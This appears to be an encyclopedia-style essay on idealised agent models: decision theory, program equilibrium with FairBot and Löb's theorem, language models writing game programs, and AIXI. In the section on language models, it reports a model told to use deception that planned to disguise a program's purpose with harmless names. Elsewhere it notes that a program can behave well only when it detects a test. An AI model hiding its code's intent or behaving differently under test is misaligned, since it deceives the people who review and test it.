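# Idealised computational models of agents and whether they describe real minds

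## What it means to model an agent as a program

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People, animals, robots, chess programs and even thermostats are agents in this sense. Some theorists study agents by modelling them as agent programs, which are fixed procedures that take observations as input and give actions as output. They specify the program and its environment, then prove what the program will do. The program often represents an idealised agent, which obeys exact rules and may have unlimited computing time or perfectly consistent preferences, neither of which exists in nature.

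Supporters say that the method yields exact laws and lets them study choice without first settling whether the will is free, since everyone agrees that a program simply follows its instructions. Critics answer that such laws hold only for systems built to satisfy them, and not for people, animals or AI systems whose behaviour comes from training. The open questions are whether the method delivers both benefits and whether its results hold for anything that wasn't built to fit them.

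### Agent functions and agent programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes an agent function from an agent program, which people conflate in ordinary talk about agents. An agent function maps histories of observations to actions. If *O*(*t*) is what the agent observes at time *t* and *A*(*t*) is what it does, then the function *f* fixes *A*(*t*) = *f*(*O*(0), *O*(1), …, *O*(*t*)). The function is like a table that lists an action for every possible history but doesn't specify how to compute it. The agent program computes the actions on a particular machine. At each time step, it takes the latest observation and the contents of its memory, and outputs an action and an updated memory. The program implements the function if it produces the action in the table for every possible history.

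Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and in between leaves it as it was. At 20 degrees, the heating stays on if the previous reading was 18 and off if it was 22. The agent function therefore needs the whole history of readings as input, not just the latest one. One program for this thermostat could store only whether the heating is on. Another could log every reading since installation and, whenever the room is between 19 and 21, search back for the last reading outside that band. Given enough memory and the same starting setting, the two programs act alike after every history, so they implement the same agent function.

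Chess has the same feature on a larger scale. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes two ways for a machine to play perfectly. It could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backward from the wins, draws and losses. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and some 40 moves a side, there are around 10¹²⁰ lines, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to make its first move. The machine could instead look up each position in a "dictionary" of correct moves, with roughly 10⁴³ entries. If the search supplied the entries, both programs would play the same moves, although nobody can build either program.

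Many agent functions cannot be implemented by any program on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian distinguish a computable function, for which some program eventually returns the right output, from a feasible one, for which some program returns it on time. Under tournament rules, there is a function that earns the most points on average against a given population of grandmasters, but no program on an ordinary personal computer implements it. A program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time and lose first. Russell and Subramanian therefore define two ideals. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest average score over the environments it may meet. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program, by the same measure, that its machine can run. In principle, a bounded-optimal program always exists. A computer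 with eight megabytes of memory, for example, can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them plays the best chess.

Most of the programs in this literature are deterministic, meaning that the present state and the input allow only one next state. In *Agents in the Real World*, Stone (2003) describes a running agent as passing through a sequence of discrete states, each following from the sensor readings and the contents of memory. The thermostat with the heating on and a reading of 20 always keeps the heating on. A chess program that lists the legal moves in a standard order and plays the first is also deterministic, but a program can instead pick a move from the list at random, which makes it nondeterministic.

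### Why theorists start from an imagined machine

The physicist Jaynes opens *Probability Theory* with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night, sees a broken jewellery-shop window, and watches a masked man crawl out with a bag of jewellery. The policeman concludes at once that the man is dishonest. Logic alone does not prove this, since the man might own the shop and, on his way home from a masquerade, be protecting his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. Jaynes wants exact, numerical rules for this kind of plausible reasoning. He thinks that asking how human brains do it leads to disputes that nobody can currently settle and that don't affect the rules.

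Jaynes therefore changes the question and designs an imaginary robot that reasons by "definite rules". He derives the rules from a few requirements, chosen so that a rational person who noticed breaking one would want to think again. Readers may reject the robot and design another. If they find that its reasoning strongly resembles their own, that is "an accomplishment of the theory, not a premise".

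Jaynes avoids controversy by limiting his subject to how one ought to reason, and he says plainly that he is not trying to explain the inconsistencies of real brains. A theorist who studies only how one ought to choose can likewise postpone the question of free will, but does not answer it. Jaynes's robot also has beliefs but no wants, so it needs something more before it can choose anything.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives another reason for starting from an ideal. It argues that people who cannot formally define the best decision are probably not ready to write shortcuts for finding it. The procedure Soares and Fallenstein want could never run, but it would show that the people who wrote it understood the problem. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. According to *MIRI's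 Approach*, the institute chooses its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even with lots of computing power and very simple goals.

Chess is the favourite precedent, and a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda* describes Shannon's unusable solution as great progress over what Edgar Allan Poe knew. Poe had argued that a human must be operating a chess "automaton" because it sometimes lost. He was right that a human was operating it, but, as Shannon points out, his argument assumes that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins. Shannon could say exactly what perfect play requires and why no machine would achieve it by brute search.

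Russell and Subramanian are less happy with ideals of this sort, because no program can be perfectly rational. They blame the ideal of perfect rationality for a wide gap between theory and practice in artificial intelligence. They also suspect, though they don't claim to have proved it, that a design that would eventually find the ideal answer may be a poor starting point for finding the best feasible program.

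To pick the best action, an agent is supposed to compare what would happen under each one, but a deterministic program in a deterministic environment will produce exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein ask which actions it "could have taken", and how anyone should construct the imaginary world in which a fixed program does something it does not do. These questions are a sharper form of the old puzzle about choice, and Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory yet answers them.

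### Utility and the intentional stance

Unlike Jaynes's robot, the agents in decision theory have a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes they prefer. When an agent does not know which outcome an act will bring, the act's expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability given the act. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

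| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella. Now suppose being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry and free 8. The outcomes are ranked in the same order as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers as well as their order.

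An agent need not contain any such numbers. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as a statement of the problem its designer has to solve. A heating engineer could score the thermostat by the hours the room spends between 19 and 21 degrees, and nothing in the thermostat would represent that score. Mathematicians have also proved representation theorems, which show that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function.

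An observer can assign beliefs and wants from outside in much the same way. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) compared three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. In the physical stance, one traces the electrical events inside it. In the design stance, one follows its program step by step. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational player with certain information and goals, and works out its best move. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program, and that a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as rational. So in practice, crediting a deterministic system with beliefs and goals can be the only way to predict it.

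Dennett did not conclude that the computer really had beliefs. Speaking of stored information instead would lead to the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system for which the stance yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. He considered the objection that one could then say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He replied that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to match. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) likewise held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if done conservatively. He later proposed a theory of choice for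 deterministic programs.

### Theorems, empirical laws and three senses of "describes"

Shannon's paper contains both a theorem and a set of empirical generalisations about chess. The theorem is that if players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. No tournament result could overturn this proof. The advice to put rooks on open files, however, summarises a great many games, and Shannon expects almost any such maxim to fail in some position.

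We can apply a theorem to real objects only by adding a claim about how those objects behave. *Geometry and Experience* (Einstein, 1921) explains this for geometry. In modern geometry, the axioms define what a straight line is, and the theorems are certain because they concern nothing outside the definitions. To learn about actual measuring rods, we must add the claim that solid bodies follow Euclid's rules for how bodies can be arranged. Only experience can show whether they do. Einstein says he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without this view of geometry, since rigid rods in a rotating frame of reference do not obey Euclid's rules.

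Russell and Subramanian prove a theorem about a machine that has a stock of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality, and a deadline at a known time. Its best program runs only one procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. For example, if the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is at 6 seconds, the machine should run only the 5-second procedure. This result is certain given the theorem's conditions, but whether a particular machine meets them is a question of fact. Their own example, an automated mail sorter, does not meet them because letters arrive at irregular intervals, which makes the deadline random and requires a different analysis.

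Einstein credits the mathematician Henri Poincaré with a way to protect a theory from such failures. We can test geometry only together with physics, so we can keep Euclidean geometry whatever we observe and change the physics instead. People protect the assumption that agents are rational in a similar way. Dennett observes that when someone acts against our expectations, we first suppose that they didn't hear or that they wanted something else, and only later doubt that they are rational. This is sensible in moderation, but without a limit it makes the theory compatible with any behaviour, so the theory predicts nothing.

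Someone who says that an idealised agent describes a mind may mean any of three things. The first is that the model correctly predicts choices nobody has yet observed. The second is that it offers an as-if description, in which some utility function and some beliefs make the recorded choices come out as the best ones, whatever actually produced them. The third is that it describes the actual mechanism, so that something inside the system really does store values and compare options. A claim about how people *should* choose is separate from all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but this does not settle whether people ought to follow it.

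As-if fit is the easiest of the three to obtain, as the lectern shows. Prediction is harder, but it can still succeed without any knowledge of the mechanism, as it does for Dennett's chess player. Establishing a mechanism usually requires a different kind of evidence. The two thermostat programs respond identically to every sequence of temperatures, so an engineer could not tell which is running from a record of readings and settings, however long. The engineer would have to open the casing, time the responses, or wait to see whether the heating goes wrong when the log fills the memory.

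## Proofs about programs that read each other's code

The method has succeeded most clearly with games in which programs can read each other's code. Mathematicians have often proved from the code of two such programs how each will act against the other, even in cases where almost everyone guesses wrong.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

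| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So defecting always gets the first player one unit more, but leaves the second with two fewer. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is still the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

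In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game so that programs make the choice. Two programmers each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program determines whether its programmer's private disk space is opened to public use. Each program is also a file, so the other program can read it before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither programmer would gain by submitting a different one.

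Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other player's, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. When both programmers submit it, both get 2. A programmer who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This works in a single game, with no reputation to protect and no chance to retaliate later. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and credits Howard and McAfee with describing it in the 1980s.

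Tennenholtz also proves a more general theorem. Each player in a game has a highest payoff they can still get when everyone else tries to minimise it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, including at random, is the result of some program equilibrium as long as it gives each of them at least that much. For example, two programs are in equilibrium if they check that they are copies of each other and then each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate, which gives them an average of 1.5 apiece. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but predicting whether players will cooperate requires knowing which programs they submit.

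CliqueBot is also fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, the two copies defect against each other. The same happens if one programmer writes in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable texts, but would then have to think of every suitable partner in advance.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out whom to cooperate with. It could run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

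FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. Peano Arithmetic can be used to prove statements about programs because we can encode programs and proofs as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

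Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, which would lead one to expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them first gave either the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one, and he got it wrong himself.

The right answer comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" only for sentences *S* that it can also prove. For example, it cannot prove "if 1 = 2 has a proof, then 1 = 2", because it would then also prove that 1 = 2. This is surprising because we might expect a sound system to be able to prove that everything it proves is true.

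For the two FairBots, let *A* be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The argument then goes as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so if *A* has a proof, *B* is true. Likewise, if *B* has a proof, *A* is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
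3. So Peano Arithmetic proves that if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Step 4 relies on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *S* is true". Suppose *L* has a proof. Then the system can prove "if *L* has a proof, then *S* is true", and it can also prove that *L* has a proof, so it can prove *S*. This reasoning also works inside the system, so the system proves "if *L* has a proof, then *S* has a proof". By assumption, it also proves "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". Together these give "if *L* has a proof, then *S* is true", which is equivalent to *L*, so the system proves *L*. It can therefore prove that *L* has a proof, and *S* follows.

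Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It sounds more generous than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, yet two CUPODs that can search through long enough proofs both defect. The argument is the same as before with the two actions exchanged. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. FairBot's cooperation therefore shouldn't be read as goodwill.

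FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against programs that always cooperate. Its search for the second proof adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. Without this axiom, it could not prove that FairBot defects against a defector. FairBot does so because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that such a search must fail without proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

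Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against a program that always cooperates, which some readers may think unkind, on the grounds that such programs need not resemble trusting people. With suitable payoffs, someone with a cold is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and the person would cooperate by infecting their friends, which nobody feels obliged to do.

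No program does best against every opponent. For any program *X*, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except *X*.

### Limited searches and simulations

FairBot as first defined can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch limits the search to proofs of up to *k* characters, and FairBot defects if the search fails. The limit can change the outcome of even a trivial game. A CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection doesn't fit in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

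Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters then *p*(*k*) is true. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The theorem requires proofs that the system can check efficiently. Writing down *k* takes very few characters (a billion has only ten digits), so the shortest proof that the FairBots cooperate grows much more slowly than the limit and fits within it once *k* is large enough. The two programs can have different text and different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will and both limits are high enough.

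Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved such results for one specific proof system and checked them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also showed that when FairBot meets CUPOD and both have the same limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues had left this case open. CUPOD's text is FairBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. In this proof system, exchanging the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If they succeed, FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects; if they fail, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The first outcome is impossible because nobody can exploit FairBot.

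The same work corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone if its proof-search limit is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole conditional true. A proof of the sentence would therefore guarantee that the sentence is true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists.

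Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a proof search of a given length finds nothing.

These laws describe programs that nobody has run to completion. The simplest search goes through every string in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50 alone. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do, just as we can know how Shannon's perfect chess player would act without being able to use it.

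The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) doesn't use proofs. With a small probability *ε*, it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. The small chance of cooperating immediately prevents an endless regress. If *ε* is 0.05 and both players submit the program, the chain of simulations has an average of 20 links. The last one cooperates, and every program further up the chain copies it. An opponent that always defects exploits this program one time in 20 and gets an average payoff of 1.1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

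According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a simulating *ε*-program and a proof-based FairBot also form a cooperative equilibrium when one player submits each. With three players, however, the *ε*-program's simulations can multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each simulation then starts an average of 2 − 2*ε* new ones. If *ε* is 0.05, that average is 1.9, and one simulation leads to more than 600 on average ten steps later.

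### What the proofs assume

The four approaches ask for different things:

| Program | Access to the opponent | Logic | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Its exact text | None | Almost none |
| FairBot, unlimited | Its code, in any language | Sound, with enough shared theorems | Unlimited |
| FairBot, limited | Its code, in any language | As above, with efficiently checkable proofs | Finite but impractical by simple search |
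| Simulating program | The ability to run it | None | About 1/*ε* nested runs for two players |

Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other, as long as both sets contain a common core strong enough for the argument. Soundness is a separate assumption, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states explicitly when deriving FairBot's cooperation. A FairBot with unsound axioms could "prove" that a defector will cooperate, and then lose to it.

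With too little computing time, a limited FairBot fails safely. It finds no proof and defects, so two of them get 1 each, as in the ordinary game. CUPOD instead cooperates when it finds no proof, so it can be exploited.

All four approaches assume that the computer runs the submitted text exactly. If it reversed the opponent's move by mistake in 1% of games, FairBot's proof about the text would still be correct, but the opponent would defect in about 1% of the games where FairBot cooperates. The problem is much worse if a player can show one program and run another, because the proof is then about a program that isn't playing.

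Duclaux and colleagues study what happens as programs learn less about each other. In their model, a program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. They prove that reading doesn't help if both players can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If neither player randomises over which program to submit, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program beforehand doesn't solve the problem if the program can distinguish a test from a real game, because it can behave well only in the test.

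For the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues ran computer experiments with eight programs. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. When programs required 80% confidence and the information concerned behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In these populations, programs spread if they earned more than average. When programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

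These thresholds were measured on eight chosen programs, not proved as theorems. They also depend on how one treats pairings whose outcomes have not yet been proved. Under the opposite convention for those pairings, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but not through a single threshold. Even with complete transparency, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, although every simulated population in the main experiment moved away from it.

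Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the exchange of code they assume is artificially perfect. They see only the slightest analogy with people's ability to read each other. Companies and governments, which have written rules, may be closer, but even there they don't think the theorems apply straightforwardly.

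### Language models as programmers

For a long time, only people wrote programs for these games, usually to prove something about them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

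The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% of the time with all the names scrambled. Mistral Small scored 40% on the original programs when it had to answer immediately, which is below chance, and 80% when it could reason first. These models are now old, and newer ones wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind the proofs of Duclaux and colleagues.

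In the main experiment, Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The model then received the opponent's code and the results, and wrote a new program. Each run had ten such cycles, and each pairing had ten runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the players one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other player's, which hurts that player.

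The programs could read their opponent's current code while playing, but they did so most often in the first cycle and much less often after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which look only at past moves. The model still responded to its opponent between cycles. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

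Players with the cooperative goal lost only a few points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

They describe these end points as approximate program equilibria, but the end points fit the theory only loosely. Tennenholtz's result concerns a game played once, where reading code is the only way to make cooperation safe. Over ten rounds, players can also reward and punish each other for past moves, so cooperation is weak evidence that code-reading works. Two programs that play plain tit for tat are also not in equilibrium. Each scores 30 against the other, but a program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects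 in the tenth would score 32. The population simulation couldn't have detected this, because it compared only three types of instruction, not every program a player might submit.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to the theory, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that inspect the opponent's code for similarity and decide accordingly. The model wrote the two players' programs separately, so their texts differed and CliqueBot would have defected. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After both cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions had suggested the method, including counting how often words like "cooperate" appear in the opponent's code. None of the programs proved anything about its opponent, and a defector could easily include such words in its code.

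The experiments give some support to the theory as a description of the programs, but much less as a description of the models that wrote them. A theorem about CliqueBot holds whether a person or a language model wrote the program. To apply program equilibrium to the models, we would have to show that they, as the programmers, choose programs that they could not improve on. The tit-for-tat programs suggest that Kimi-K2 did not always do this, and its choices varied with the goal in its instructions.

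The models were also never transparent in the way the theorems require. One Kimi-K2 player with the deceptive goal produced a plan for a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next move, with instructions to the developer to disguise this with harmless names and comments. The opponent could read the resulting program, but not the plan or the model that wrote it.

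## Proofs about a universal learning agent, and where they fail

FairBot and similar agents can read their opponent's code, but most agents have to learn from experience how their surroundings work. The best-known idealised agent of this kind is AIXI, from Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter acknowledged from the start that no computer can run it.

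### The formula

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent and its environment are two programs that take turns. At step *k* the agent outputs an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns a percept *e*ₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible by the final step *m*. If it knew the environment's program, it could work out the result of every plan and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know the program, so it averages over all of them:

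*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*e*ₖ) max(*a*ₖ₊₁) Σ(*e*ₖ₊₁) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [(*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ(*q*) 2⁻ˡ]

The symbol in brackets after each Σ or max is the one that varies. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every environment program *q* that would return the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ if the agent took the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. This excludes any program that wrongly predicted a past percept. Each program has a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. The term before this sum adds up the future rewards. Each Σ(*e*) averages over what the agent might see next, and each max(*a*) assumes that the agent will choose the best action given what it has seen. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest resulting score.

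Suppose that only two programs fit the history, that they are 10 and 12 bits long, and that one step remains. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, so its expected reward is 0.8. Pressing the right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer, so its expected reward is 0.6, and AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 instead of 3, its expected reward would be 1 and AIXI would press right. AIXI is uncomputable because the real sum has infinitely many programs, many of which never finish running, and no general procedure can identify those.

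### What Hutter proved

Hutter proved that if a computable rule generates the percepts, even one that involves chance, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The result covers only the actions AIXI takes, so if AIXI never opens a door, it may never learn what is behind it.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments, using the same weights as the formula, because it is defined to maximise that average.

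Hutter's main claim was that no agent could learn significantly faster than AIXI across all problems, but he wrote only that he expected this to be true. One of his examples shows why it is hard to state what an optimal learner should achieve. In one world, a first action of 0 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every later step, and a first action of 1 leads to hell, with no reward. In another world, the two are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't avoid hell in both, because either action leads there in one of them. Hutter therefore turned to relative results. If some policy eventually earns as much as possible in every environment of a given class, then a version of AIXI restricted to that class does so too. Problems of choosing among slot machines with unknown odds form one class that has such a policy.

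### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on the universal machine that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Hutter wrote that it also affects AIXI only slightly.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend completely on the choice of universal machine. They start from any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, and construct an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. Then they choose a machine that gives this environment most of the weight. As long as the agent presses left, both hypotheses predict the same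 percepts, so experience never shifts weight from one to the other. If the punishing environment has 10/11 of the weight, and the most reward an agent can get is 1, then a deviation is worth at most 1/11. AIXI will therefore keep pressing left for as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, any policy can be its only optimal policy, given the right choice of machine. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, so the earlier result doesn't distinguish AIXI's policy from any other. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". As with Dennett's lectern, anyone can describe a system as acting like AIXI, but the description has no content unless they fix the machine in advance.

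There is no agreed way to identify a natural machine, which weakens the objection that these machines are contrived. Extra exploration reduces the problem, because it forces the agent to try actions that it predicts will have bad outcomes.

### A world that contains the agent

In Hutter's setup, the agent and the environment each have a memory that the other cannot reach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their brain. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and that world can damage or alter it.

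The separation between agent and environment makes choice easy to analyse. AIXI feeds each possible action to the same environment programs and compares the results. This no longer works once the agent's own program is part of the environment. Soares and Fallenstein asked what it would mean, in that case, for a fixed program to take an action other than the one it does take.

The separation between agent and environment also limits the theorems. Hutter's convergence result requires the true environment to be among those AIXI considers, and AIXI considers only computable environments. Because AIXI itself is not computable, it gives no weight to any world that contains AIXI.

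Suppose two AIXIs repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. The first agent's environment consists of the rules and the second agent. A program for this environment would have to compute the second agent's moves, which no program can do, so the true environment has no weight in the first agent's sum. The same is true for the second agent. If each simulated the other, neither would ever finish. They also could not both predict each other's definite moves correctly, since the first would then match and the second would avoid matching. At least one would have to be unpredictable, but AIXI has no reason to randomise unless two actions have exactly equal scores.

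Hutter's theorem does not apply to two AIXIs playing each other, but that does not prove they would play badly. Each might still detect, for example, that the other shows heads 70% of the time.

A larger class of environments does not necessarily help, because the best response to a class often lies outside it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One class contains all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. This is no longer true if tit for tat is added. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains its own best responses. It matters because Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in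 a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each gives some initial weight to what the others actually do.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program may consult. A program can ask it whether some program, which may also consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above, say, one half. This seems to allow a paradox, because a program could ask whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, making any definite answer false. The oracle instead answers at random, with equal chances, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. At that probability the rules allow either answer, so there is no contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare the problem to a map that is part of its own territory.

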